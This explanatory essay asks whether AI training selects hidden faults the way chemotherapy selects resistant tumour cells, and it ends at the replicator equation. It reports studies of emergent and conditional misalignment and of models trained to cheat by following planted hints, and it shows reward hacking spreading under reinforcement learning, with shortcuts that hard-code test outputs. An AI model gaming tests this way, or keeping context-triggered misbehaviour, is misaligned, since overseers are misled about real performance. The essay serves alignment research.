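# Does AI development select among variants the way cancer therapy selects among cells?

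## How cancer treatment selects resistant cells

Drug resistance in cancer is the ability of some tumour cells to survive a drug that kills other cells of the same tumour. It is a major reason why treatment fails. Often the tumour shrinks at first, sometimes until scans no longer detect it, but months or years later it grows back and the drug has stopped working. Biologists explain this as natural selection among the cells of one body.

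AI developers also make many variants, test them, keep some and drop the rest. They save copies of a model during training and pick one to release. They may discard a model that does badly on a safety test and build the next one from a model that did well. If the test misses a certain fault, the models left after years of testing might be the ones with that fault, just as the cells left after treatment are the ones the drug could not kill. Whether this is likely depends on how closely AI development matches the conditions under which tumours become resistant.

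### From one cell to a resistant tumour

A tumour typically grows from a single cell. Each time a cell divides, it copies about 6.6 billion letters of DNA and makes some errors. *Why tyrosine kinase inhibitor resistance is common in advanced gastrointestinal stromal tumors* uses an error rate between one in a billion and one in 100 million per letter, or roughly 7 to 66 new errors per division. As its cells divide, the tumour therefore becomes a mixture of slightly different cells.

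Most of these errors don't affect how a cell responds to a drug, but a few make it resistant. *A Stochastic Model for the Origin and Treatment of Tumors* (Coldman and Goldie, 1986) lists the known kinds: a cell may take up less of the drug, pump more of it out, change the molecule that the drug attacks, or make extra copies of that molecule. The cell's descendants inherit the change. Without the drug, it gives them little benefit, so they stay rare.

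In experimental tumours, a given dose of treatment kills a roughly constant proportion of the sensitive cells, however many there are. Suppose a tumour has a billion cells, 100 of them fully resistant, and each dose kills 99.9% of the sensitive ones. Suppose also that both kinds multiply tenfold between doses.

| Moment | Sensitive cells | Resistant cells | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 1,000,000,000 | 100 | 0.00001% |
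| After dose 1 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After dose 2 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9% |
| After dose 3 | 100 | 10,000 | 99% |

The tumour has shrunk to a hundred-thousandth of its size, and by any clinical measure the treatment has succeeded. But nearly every remaining cell is now resistant. After five more intervals of tenfold growth, there are a billion cells again, and further doses of the same drug have little effect on them.

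Real tumours show the same pattern. Some lung cancers depend on a mutated form of EGFR, a protein that passes growth signals into the cell, and doctors treat them with drugs that block it. A further mutation, T790M, makes cells resistant to the first generation of these drugs. According to *Multidimensional tumor heterogeneity and its role in therapeutic resistance*, a recent review, very sensitive tests find T790M in untreated tumours at frequencies of 0.01 to 1%, and the cells carrying it multiply rapidly once treatment begins.

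A cell can also survive treatment for reasons its descendants don't inherit. It may be in the brain, where many drugs barely penetrate, or far from a blood vessel, or it may be resting while the drug attacks only dividing cells. Such cells make a cure harder, but their descendants are no more resistant than other cells once they leave the protected site or start dividing. Coldman and Goldie argue that only heritable resistance directly predicts the pattern doctors commonly see, in which a tumour responds at first and then regrows in the same place while the patient is still taking the drug.

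### Lewontin's three conditions

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin gave the standard statement of what natural selection requires. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles:

1. The individuals in a population differ in their form, functioning or behaviour.
2. The different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, depending on the environment.
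3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations.

As long as all three conditions hold, the population changes. Lewontin stressed that this is true for any mechanism of inheritance, including cultural inheritance, so long as offspring resemble their parents in reproductive success. He also stressed that selection does not require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are under selection if one divides faster than the other.

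The individuals under selection do not have to be organisms. Lewontin described experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues on RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, which copied itself in a test tube with the help of an enzyme. A mutant RNA appeared that resisted a substance that slows copying. With the substance present, the original took 4.1 minutes to double and the mutant took 2.0, but both took 1.0 minute without it. The mutant's advantage came entirely from the added substance, just as a resistant cell's advantage comes from the drug. Lewontin counted tumour growth as natural selection among cells, and chemotherapy and radiation as environmental factors that select against dividing cells.

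The conditions can also be met whether or not anyone is choosing. The philosopher Boudry (2025) points out in *The Selfish Machine* that dog breeding meets all three, although breeders chose the traits, mostly friendliness. He also accepts that markets select among AI systems. Selection, then, is any process that keeps or multiplies some variants and drops others according to a trait they have. Variants are versions that differ in such a trait, and inheritance means that survivors pass their traits to the next round. The filter is whatever does the sorting, such as a drug or a test.

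### Why the number of cells matters

Lewontin's conditions imply that if a tumour contains a resistant cell, that cell will spread under treatment. At the end of the 1970s, the oncologist James Goldie and the statistician Andrew Coldman proposed that whether a tumour contains such a cell depends on the tumour's size.

Their reasoning is short. Each division adds one cell, so a tumour that has grown from one cell to N cells, with no deaths, has gone through N − 1 divisions. Let μ be the chance that a division produces a resistant cell. The chance that none of the N − 1 divisions did so is (1 − μ) multiplied by itself N − 1 times, and for a small μ this is almost exactly

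exp(−μ(N − 1)).

Many accounts drop the "− 1", which makes no practical difference. For example, *Mechanisms of Drug Resistance in Veterinary Oncology* gives the formula as exp(−αN), where α is the mutation rate. If the drug kills every sensitive cell and no resistant ones, the formula also gives the chance of a cure.

If μ is 10⁻⁸ (one in 100 million), a tumour of 10⁷ cells has about a 0.90 chance of containing no resistant cell. That chance falls to 0.37 at 10⁸ cells and 0.00005 at 10⁹. A million tumour cells take up about a cubic millimetre, so a tumour goes from probably having no resistant cells to almost certainly having some as it grows from ten cubic millimetres to one cubic centimetre. The turning point is where N is about 1/μ, so a higher mutation rate moves it to smaller tumours. At a rate of 10⁻⁶, a tumour of one cubic millimetre already has a better than 60% chance of containing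 a resistant cell. The value 10⁻⁸ is cautious, since it corresponds to ten possible resistance mutations at the lowest error rate per letter given above.

One of the formula's simplifications is that cells never die, and Coldman and Goldie removed it in the 1986 paper. A tumour with many cell deaths needs more divisions to reach a given size, so a larger share of its cells ends up resistant. In the model, such tumours are still no harder to cure, because resistant lines also die out more often and the two effects nearly cancel. Coldman and Goldie also state that the calculation is irrelevant in two cases. The tumour may disappear despite resistance if the drug still harms resistant cells enough to make them dwindle, and the drug will fail without any mutation if it cannot make even the sensitive cells dwindle.

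### Resistance that arises before the drug

Goldie and Coldman's calculation assumes that resistant cells appear by chance while the tumour grows, with or without a drug. The classic evidence that this can happen comes from bacteria.

When a virus that attacks bacteria enters a culture of *E. coli*, the cloudy liquid clears within hours as the cells burst. Later it often turns cloudy again with bacteria that resist the virus and pass that resistance to their descendants. Some biologists believed that contact with the virus made a few bacteria resistant, while others believed that a few had already mutated and the virus only killed the rest. Biologists couldn't tell which view was right by examining a survivor, because its offspring would be resistant either way.

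Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, counted resistant bacteria to settle whether a virus causes resistance or only selects for it. They grew many separate cultures, each from a few hundred bacteria at most, and then spread them on plates covered with virus. If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of surviving contact, so the counts should vary between cultures only as rare independent events do, with a variance about equal to the mean. If resistance instead arises by mutation during growth, the counts depend on when the mutations occur. A mutation in the last generation leaves one resistant cell, while a mutation ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant bacteria, and an occasional one should contain a great many. Luria and Delbrück compared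 this to a slot machine, which usually returns less than the player puts in and occasionally pays a jackpot.

To check their method, they took repeated samples from a single culture. In one such test the mean was 16.7 resistant colonies and the variance 15, as sampling alone would produce. In a series of 87 separate cultures, however, 29 contained no resistant bacteria, 17 contained exactly one, and four contained more than 200. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. This large variation between cultures showed that the bacteria had become resistant before they met the virus.

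The spread was somewhat larger than the theory predicted, and Luria and Delbrück could only suggest reasons for the excess. They were also lucky in the bacterial strain they used. Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *The Luria-Delbrück Fluctuation Test*, note that biologists have since discovered other ways bacteria resist viruses, and that a different strain might have given results that were harder to interpret.

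Luria and Delbrück worked out the mutation rate from the share of cultures without any resistant bacteria, which was one third. For a culture that starts from one cell, their equations put the expected share at exactly exp(−μ(N − 1)), which is the tumour formula. These equations also imply that a tumour of a billion cells with μ at 10⁻⁸ has about 207 resistant cells on average, but a likely number for any single tumour is nearer 23, because a few very early mutations pull the average up. Chance can therefore make two tumours of the same size and type respond quite differently to the same drug.

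A recent study of human tumour tissue reversed the logic of the bacterial experiment. In *Epigenetic Heritability of Cell Plasticity Drives Cancer Drug Resistance*, researchers marked the cells of an organoid, a miniature tumour grown in the laboratory, with DNA barcodes that their descendants inherit. They then divided the cells into three groups per drug and treated each group. Because all the groups came from one pool, any resistant lines already in the pool should survive in every group. Under targeted drugs, which attack a specific molecule, almost the same barcodes did survive in all three groups. The researchers did not find this repeatable, heritable resistance under chemotherapy.

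Chance mutation before treatment is well established, but Greene, Gevertz and Sontag's mathematical study of spontaneous and induced resistance cites evidence that a drug can also cause the genetic or other changes that protect a cell. The study shows that this can alter how a tumour responds to treatment. *A Systematic Review of Evidence for the Cost of Therapeutic Resistance* explains that a cell can become drug-tolerant without any change in its DNA, and that its descendants can inherit such changes. A tumour may therefore become resistant even if it contained no resistant cells when treatment began, a case that Goldie and Coldman's formula does not cover.

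### Several drugs at once

If a cancer almost always contains some cell that resists a given drug, an obvious remedy is to give two drugs that fail for different reasons. A cell that survives the first is then still likely to die from the second.

Combining two drugs can make resistance far less likely. Suppose that one mutation defeats drug A, another defeats drug B, each arises at a rate of 10⁻⁸ per division, and no mutation defeats both. The chance that a cell acquires both mutations at the same division is 10⁻¹⁶. This understates the risk of double resistance, because a cell can acquire one mutation and its descendants the other. Bozic et al., in *Evolutionary dynamics of cancer in response to targeted combination therapy*, derived formulas that also count these two-step routes. For a tumour of a billion cells, ignoring cell death, the formulas give a chance of about four in a million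 that some cell resists both drugs. For either drug alone, a resistant cell is nearly certain.

The benefit of combining two drugs depends on cells needing a different mutation to resist each one. If a single mutation protects against both, again at a rate of 10⁻⁸, the formula of Bozic et al. reduces to the one for a single drug, and the chance that a billion-cell tumour contains no cell resistant to both is back at 0.00005. Bozic et al. conclude from their model, which they built on data from 20 melanoma patients, that one such mutation among the genome's 6.6 billion letters is enough to undo the benefit of the combination.

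Timing also matters. Suppose a doctor gives drug A until it fails and only then switches to B. By then the tumour may have regrown to a billion cells, all resistant to A, and at least one of them almost certainly resists B as well, so B is likely to fail too. *Treatment of evolving cancers will require dynamic decision support* recounts that, when side effects rule out giving the drugs together, Goldie and Coldman used mathematics to argue for alternating them rapidly and starting as early as possible. It is less clear how much this changed medicine. *Therapy's Shadow*, a history of the field, says that in practice their recommendations served to justify what doctors were already doing.

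### Five questions

In the cases that follow, "resistance-like dynamics" means that a filter repeatedly removes some variants and the survivors produce the next generation, so the variants the filter misses make up a growing share of the population. Five questions help decide whether a process works this way, and the answers for a tumour are below.

1. *How many variants exist at once?* A great many. *Combination of Two but Not Three Current Targeted Drugs Can Improve Therapy*, a modelling study of a form of leukaemia, starts treatment at between 10⁸ and 10¹³ cells. At μ = 10⁻⁸ that means somewhere between one and 100,000 separate mutations to resistance before the first dose.

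2. *Do new variants arise by chance, or does something steer them?* Mostly by chance. The mutations in Luria and Delbrück's cultures happened with no virus present, so the virus could not have prompted them. Resistance that a drug induces is a partial exception.

3. *Do the survivors become parents?* Yes, in the most literal way. A surviving cell divides, and its daughters receive its DNA with at most a few dozen errors among billions of letters, so the trait that saved the parent almost always saves them too.

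4. *Does the filter measure the wanted trait or a proxy?* A proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what one is really after. The doctor wants to remove every cell that could regrow the tumour. The drug acts on something that most of those cells have in common, such as frequent division or a protein of a particular shape. A lung cancer cell with T790M has lost the feature that the drug acts on and is still a cancer cell. If a drug could act on malignancy itself, a cell could escape only by ceasing to be dangerous.

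5. *Is the same filter applied again?* Usually, until it visibly fails. In the worked example one dose raises the resistant share only to 0.01%, and it is the second and third doses that take it to 99%. A second drug with a different weakness breaks the pattern.

### Terms from AI development

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot is a very large network of simple calculations. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output for a given input. In a *training run*, a developer's computers adjust the weights step by step using a large body of data. The usual method, gradient descent, repeatedly shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the model's error. Researchers dispute whether it resembles evolution at all. A *checkpoint* is a copy of the weights saved during a training run. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a trained model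 on a smaller, more specific set of data. An *evaluation* is a test of a model's abilities or behavior that helps people decide what to do with the model.

A model's weights are the closest counterpart to a cell's DNA, since copying them copies the model's behaviour. Tumour cells make errors when they copy their DNA, and these errors produce variants without outside intervention. But computers copy files without errors, so a thousand copies of a model are identical until someone trains or alters them.

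## One model changed by gradient descent

To stop a finished model from giving dangerous medical advice, a developer would usually fine-tune it, which means training it on hundreds or thousands of questions, each paired with a good answer. There are proofs that link this kind of training to natural selection. In some experiments, a behaviour partly came back after fine-tuning had nearly removed it, even though a process that starts and ends with a single model looks like the least promising place to find anything like drug resistance.

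### How one step changes the model

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next piece of text. During fine-tuning, the computer measures a *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the good answer a low probability. It then works out the *gradient*, which lists for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. One step of gradient descent changes all the weights together:

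new weights = old weights − η × gradient

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets how far the weights move. Developers usually compute each gradient from a small random batch of examples, a method called stochastic gradient descent.

A toy model with a single weight w shows how repeated gradient steps reduce a bad behaviour. The model chooses between a good and a bad answer, and the chance of the bad one is p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). If the loss is −log(1 − p), its slope with respect to w is p, so with a learning rate of η = 1, each step lowers w by p. Starting from a 70% chance of the bad answer, ten steps bring it down to about 11%, eleven more to 5%, and a further 80 or so to 1%. Each correction is proportional to the remaining chance of the bad answer, so training slows as the behaviour becomes rare and never eliminates it.

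Gradient descent works differently from a cancer drug, although these figures look a little like those of a shrinking tumour. A drug kills sensitive cells and leaves resistant ones as they were. Gradient descent updates the model's only set of weights, overwriting the old values with new ones, so no other version is left unchanged.

### Blind mutation that follows the gradient

Gradient descent calculates which way to go, whereas mutations are blind. This seems a deep difference, but it matters less than one might expect. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, studied a way of training a single network that never calculates a gradient:

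1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with mean zero and variance σ².
2. Measure the resulting change in the loss, ΔU.
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutant. If it has, keep the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise return to the previous network.
4. Repeat.

The number β sets how strict the filter is. At β = 0 every mutant passes, and at β = ∞ only mutants that don't raise the loss pass. Whitelam and colleagues proved that for finite β, as the mutations become very small, the weights x change according to

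dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) × gradient + noise.

The first term is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. The second is Gaussian white noise, meaning independent random changes with no preferred direction. Averaged over many separate runs, the noise cancels out and leaves only gradient descent. When β is infinite, the average movement still follows the gradient downhill, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the slope is. This corresponds to clipped gradient descent, which limits the length of a step.

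The reason is easy to see with one weight. Suppose the loss rises by 2 per unit of weight, β is 10, and each mutation moves the weight by 0.001, up or down with equal chance. A downward move always passes. An upward move raises the loss by 0.002 and passes 98.0% of the time. The average movement per attempt is therefore −0.0000099, close to the −0.00001 that the formula predicts. If the mutations are ten times larger, the true average falls 9% short of the formula. At the smaller size, each individual move is about a hundred times larger than the average drift, so a single run needs roughly 10,000 attempts before the drift stands out from the noise.

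The proof works for any network design and any loss, and it doesn't require a population. In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues found the same match with gradient descent for finite mutations, in both shallow and deep networks. They note that more complicated evolutionary methods, such as those that mutate the network's structure, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

A similar argument covers a simplified form of natural selection. A parent splits into an exact clone and a mutant, and one of the two becomes the ancestor of all later generations, with a chance that rises with its fitness advantage. The argument assumes that the genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers, that fitness depends on the genome alone, that no genes pass between lineages, and that mutations are tiny and equally likely in every direction. Every mutation then has an equally likely mirror image that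 changes fitness by the opposite amount. Selection favours whichever of the two increases fitness, so the average step points exactly along the gradient of fitness. The argument also holds for larger populations if mutations are so rare that each one spreads or dies out before the next appears, or if genes eventually mix through the whole population.

Real organisms break most of these assumptions. For example, DNA comes in discrete letters, and a trait that helps today may not help once competitors adapt. Even if every assumption held, two differences from ordinary gradient descent would remain.

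Gradient descent and the selection model differ in the size of their steps and in their noise. Plain gradient descent has a constant learning rate, while the selection model's effective learning rate can change with the steepness of the slope, depending on how strongly fitness affects survival. The noise in stochastic gradient descent comes from the random choice of examples, so it has a pattern. Suppose every example pushes two particular weights up together or down together, and these pushes average to zero. Random batches will then always move the two weights in the same direction, while blind mutations will move them in opposite directions as often as in the same direction.

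A defender of the equivalence can answer that developers already use many variants of gradient descent that rescale the steps or add momentum, and that everyone treats these as one family. The selection model then belongs to that family too, even if it doesn't exactly match any member. This answer works well for step size, especially since the filter in Whitelam and colleagues' procedure gives a constant learning rate whenever β is finite, but less well for noise. It also makes the claim of equivalence less informative. Any method that tries tiny changes in all directions and prefers the better ones must follow the gradient on average, because nothing else in the setup singles out a direction. We therefore learn little about which traits either method will leave behind from knowing that they share this property.

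### The Price equation

The comparison can also start from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolutionary change. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) argues that natural selection, gradient descent and many other learning methods have the same mathematical form.

The Price equation describes how the average of some trait θ changes in a population. Let w be how fast a variant grows relative to the population, scaled so that the average w is 1. Then

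change in average θ = Cov(w, θ) + E(wΔθ).

The covariance, Cov(w, θ), is positive when variants with more of the trait grow faster. The second part, E(wΔθ), is the average change within variants, weighted by their growth. The equation divides the change in the trait's average into these two parts, whatever causes the growth or change.

In the tumour example, the resistant cells grew from 1,000 to 10,000 between just after the second dose and just after the third, while the sensitive cells fell from 10,000 to 100. Relative to the whole tumour, resistant cells grew by a factor of 10.89 and sensitive cells by a factor of 0.01, a difference of 10.88. If each resistant cell is scored 1 and each sensitive cell 0, the variance of the scores at the start of this interval was 0.083. Multiplying the difference in growth by the variance gives 0.90, which accounts for the whole rise in the resistant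 share from 0.09 to 0.99. The second part of the equation is zero because no individual cell changed. At the first dose, the difference in growth was about 999, but the variance was only one in ten million, so the resistant share rose by just 0.01 percentage points.

Frank rewrites the equation as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ.

The *force* f is the slope of performance against the trait, which is 10.88 in the tumour example. The *metric* M rescales the force. In a population it is the variance of the trait, or a table of variances and covariances if there are several traits. The *bias* b covers changes that happen in some other way, such as changes within the variants. The *noise* ξ is random and averages zero. Applied to the two cases here, the terms look like this:

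| Term | Treated tumour | Gradient descent on one model |
|---|---|---|
| Force f | Growth advantage of resistant cells | The gradient, with its sign reversed |
| Metric M | Variance of resistance among the cells | The learning rate, or a separate scale for each weight |
| Bias b | Changes within living cells, such as resistance that a drug induces | Momentum, which carries part of earlier steps forward |
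| Noise ξ | Chance deaths and divisions | The random choice of training examples |

To get from a population to a single model, Frank lets the variants cluster ever more tightly around their average. The slope across the population then becomes the gradient at a single point. The variances shrink towards zero, so another quantity has to take the role of M, and in plain gradient descent it is a constant.

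Frank calls his result a mathematical structure rather than an empirical hypothesis, and at its core a way of dividing change into parts. No experiment could refute it, so we can't use it to determine whether a fine-tuned model still carries a trait that its developer tried to remove.

### A limit that leaves out rare survivors

Under the conditions given by Whitelam and colleagues and by Frank, the link between selection and gradient descent becomes exact only as the differences among variants shrink to nothing. Drug resistance, however, needs a population varied enough to contain a few cells that survive a dose that kills their neighbours, as cells with the T790M mutation do in lung cancer. The mathematics therefore connects gradient descent to selection by removing the variation that makes tumours resistant, although neither Whitelam and colleagues nor Frank draws this conclusion.

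With only one model, the trait has no variance, so the covariance in the Price equation is exactly zero and the whole change falls into the second term, which covers changes within variants. In these terms, gradient descent resembles a drug that converts cells rather than one that kills them. Similarly, in Goldie and Coldman's formula, the chance that no resistant variant exists is exp(−μ(N − 1)), which equals 1 when N = 1, whatever the mutation rate μ.

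Whitelam and colleagues' procedure does produce variants, but only one at a time, and each mutant either replaces its predecessor or disappears. A rejected mutant can't persist as a small minority until it does better on a later test, the way resistant cells persist in a tumour before the first dose.

So the first three of the five questions get quite different answers here than they do for a tumour. Only one variant exists at a time. Its changes are mostly steered, since the gradient points towards whatever the developer's examples reward, and chance enters mainly through the random batches. Each set of weights is the only parent of the next, so the model inherits everything but has no rivals. By the definition of selection as keeping some variants and dropping others, this is not selection. (Reinforcement learning, which samples several answers from one model and rewards the better ones,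 is a different matter.)

The answers to the other two questions are closer to those for a tumour. The loss is a proxy, because it measures the model's responses to the chosen examples, while the developer cares about its responses to all inputs. The same filter also acts repeatedly, over hundreds or thousands of steps. Repetition can't increase the share of surviving variants, though, because there is only one model. A bad behaviour that outlasts fine-tuning must persist within that model's weights.

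### Evolution and selective breeding

Much of the public debate about training and evolution concerns a different question, whether a trained AI will have the goals its developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, use evolution as a warning because natural selection shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception.

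*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the book's online supplement, also explains where the comparison breaks down. Natural selection and gradient descent both adjust inner settings blindly until the outward behaviour fits. But natural selection has to fit everything it learns into a genome of about 3 billion letters, or 750 megabytes, and it learns only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes an adjustment for billions or trillions of weights from every batch of text. Yudkowsky and Soares think these limits on natural selection explain why it sometimes produced real friendliness. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and genes that made them friendly were a simple way to do it, since a genome has no room for a complete guide to when lying helps. Gradient descent has room for enormous numbers of separate patterns, so it has less need to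 find the simple one.

If they are right, this also matters for suppressed behaviour, because a method with that much flexibility can teach a model to answer one kind of question well without changing its answers to other kinds.

Others object that the contraception example shows nothing about AI. Evolution selects genomes, and each genome builds a brain that learns for a lifetime and loses almost everything it learned at death. If a brain makes two updates per second, it makes about 1.2 billion of them in a 20-year generation, during which the species' genes change once. Gradient descent instead directly changes the weights that produce a model's behaviour. Each person's brain also learns afresh from its own surroundings, so on this view contraception is not a case of one trained system failing when its conditions change. If the mechanism behind an evolutionary outcome is missing from AI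 training, the outcome is no evidence about AI. The same standard applies to cancer, because a single model under gradient descent lacks the mechanism behind drug resistance, which is selection among cells.

A newer argument, from January 2026, is that training resembles selective breeding more than evolution in the wild. Developers choose the training text and the rewards, much as breeders choose which animals reproduce. Dogs are an encouraging example. Over thousands of years beside humans, they developed lower levels of stress hormones than wolves and a strong hormonal response to human faces, and many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. On this argument, the comparison is imperfect, but mostly in ways that favour gradient descent. Breeders must wait for useful mutations, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example. A dog's genome contains nothing like the idea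 of what people want from a companion, whereas a language model can represent that idea in detail.

A developer sets the aim of training much as a breeder sets the aim of breeding, but breeding selects among many animals. A breeder who removes every dog that bites in front of him may, over many litters, end up with dogs that bite only when he isn't there. That outcome would resemble resistance, but it depends on having many litters to select from, and a developer who fine-tunes one model has no such population. The comparison fits better when a developer picks among several saved or altered models.

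### Can a behaviour survive inside the weights?

Researchers have tested this with models they deliberately made worse. One common method uses *emergent misalignment*, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad data starts to behave badly on unrelated topics. For example, a model fine-tuned only to write code with security flaws may suggest taking expired medicines to someone who says they are bored.

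A little more training can undo much of this kind of damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning such a model on correct health information for just 35 steps lowered its rate of misaligned answers to 0.5%. But a model repaired with correct code was afterwards less likely to write insecure code than one repaired with good health advice, so the health advice had not repaired everything. The paper suggests that training on the original subject reverses the damage more effectively, while training on another subject mainly suppresses its spread.

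A quick drop in bad answers is weak evidence that a behaviour has gone. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. In their first runs, 40 safe examples were enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the risky advice returned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared and the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The 35-step repair involved a different model and different data, so it may not share this flaw.

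A stronger test is to train the model further and see whether the behaviour returns. He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-20B, an openly released model from OpenAI, in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code, asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, and had another model score the answers. They then fine-tuned it on 500 general safety examples to correct it, and trained the corrected model on insecure code again. For comparison, they trained the original model on the same insecure code.

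| Model | Misaligned answers at the start | After 2,000 insecure examples | After 18,000 insecure examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.45% | 13.31% | 26.52% |
| Misaligned model after correction | 3.83% | 7.21% | 14.82% |

Before the correction, the misaligned model had given bad answers 29.5% of the time. The corrected model (second row) relearned this behaviour more slowly than the original model (first row), which had never had it. A hidden remnant of the trait should have made relearning faster, so it is less likely that the trait survived the correction and was growing back. A remnant could still have survived if the 500 safety examples, which the original model never saw, protected the corrected model.

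He and colleagues also tested whether the behaviour would return after further training with no bad examples. They trained the corrected model on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 3.62% to 0.88%. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar result in a different setting, where further harmless fine-tuning left the models' misalignment mostly unchanged. The researchers saw no sign of the drift suggested by earlier work, in which "elastic" models move back towards what they learned from their original training text.

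A narrower habit did partly return. He and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen option E. They measured how often a hint turned a right answer into the planted wrong one. The rate was 26.1% in the original model and 70.3% after this training. Corrective fine-tuning on 1,000 questions with hints and honest answers cut it to 5.9%. Training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning problems, none of which rewarded cheating, then raised it to 11.1%. That was still well below the original model's rate, so the unrelated training may only have undone part of the correction. In a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the same sequence moved the rate only from 3.9% to 4.5%, which is within the variation between runs.

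The clearest evidence of a leftover trait, though a faint one, comes from changing the questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations. After all 10,000, the model almost never gave misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when the researchers asked for the answers as Python code, which resembled the original bad data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common. They made up 0.41% of the total, mostly on two of the eight questions, compared with 0% for a GPT-4o without this training.

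The effect was much larger when Dubiński and colleagues mixed the good and bad data together from the start. When insecure code made up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard test and 22.3% of the time when the prompt asked for code. In another experiment, 20% of the training recipes were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The resulting model answered ordinary questions safely, but gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip. Yudkowsky and Soares expect gradient descent to allow separate patterns like these, limited to certain contexts.

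The nearest parallel in cancer is a drug-sensitive cell that survives in the brain because little of the drug reaches it. Likewise, the harmless conversations contained few prompts that looked like the insecure code, so they put little pressure on the model's behaviour in that setting. Unlike a surviving cell, which divides and can regrow the tumour, a behaviour inside a model becomes more common only if later training strengthens it or users write more of the prompts that trigger it.

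If coverage is the problem, the effects of corrective training should last longer when it covers more situations. He and colleagues tested one version of this idea. Earlier research had found that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so they gave the model the opening part of a bad answer and rewarded it for recovering. With this method the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 1.02% of the time, and 1.67% after 18,000 more insecure examples, compared with 14.82% after ordinary corrective training. But in Qwen3-4B, where specific hints triggered the cheating, ordinary fine-tuning against those hints held up better after 2,000 new cheating examples.

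## Reinforcement learning, where answers compete

The fine-tuning described so far needs someone to prepare examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method for mathematics and programming in particular, because a computer can check the results. There is still only one model, but it gives many different answers to the same question, and those answers are the varied population.

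### How a score changes the model

One common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works like this:

1. The model writes a group of answers to one question, say 16. They differ because the model picks each next piece of text at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program scores each answer. For a programming question, it may run some tests and give 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
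3. The computer subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
4. A gradient step makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

An answer's advantage depends on how many of the other answers pass. If 8 of the 16 pass, each of those 8 has an advantage of 1. If only one passes, its advantage is about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces a single passing answer to a hard question.

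The tests are a proxy for what the developer wants, and a model can sometimes pass them without doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*. For example, a model might write a program that contains the expected outputs for the test cases but no method for computing them.

### A shortcut that the tests miss

Suppose a model's answers to a programming question are of three kinds:

- Honest attempts make up 90% of the answers and pass the tests 30% of the time.
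- A shortcut that the tests catch makes up 9.9% and never passes.
- A shortcut that the tests miss makes up 0.1% and always passes.

Suppose also that each kind's share grows in proportion to its pass rate, as under plain selection. The shares then change as follows:

| Round | Honest attempts | Caught shortcut | Missed shortcut | Answers that pass | Answers that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
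| Start | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 27.1% | 27.0% |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% | 30.3% | 29.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 0% | 1.2% | 30.9% | 29.6% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 0% | 4.0% | 32.8% | 28.8% |
| 4 | 87.9% | 0% | 12.1% | 38.4% | 26.4% |
| 5 | 68.6% | 0% | 31.4% | 52.0% | 20.6% |
| 6 | 39.6% | 0% | 60.4% | 72.3% | 11.9% |

The first round is a real improvement because the caught shortcut disappears. But the missed shortcut passes 3.3 times as often as an honest attempt, so its ratio to honest attempts grows by that factor every round. In round six it comes to make up more than half of all attempts. By then the pass rate has more than doubled, while the share of real solutions has fallen by more than half. A developer who looks only at the pass rate would see steady progress.

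The shortcut's advantage depends on how hard the question is. If honest attempts passed 90% of the time, the ratio would grow by a factor of only 1.1 per round.

The model also has to write the missed shortcut at least once before training can reward it. The chance that it doesn't appear in n answers is 0.999ⁿ, or about exp(−0.001n), which has the same form as Goldie and Coldman's formula for tumours. That chance is 98% for 16 answers, 94% for 64 and 37% for 1,000. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in its model of GRPO, a kind of answer whose share is exactly zero stays at zero. A correct answer that the model never writes can't spread either, which limits what the method can teach.

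### The replicator equation and the policy gradient

The table uses a step-by-step version of the *replicator equation*, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread. If p_i is the share of type i, r_i its reward and r̄ the average reward, then

dp_i/dt = p_i(r_i − r̄).

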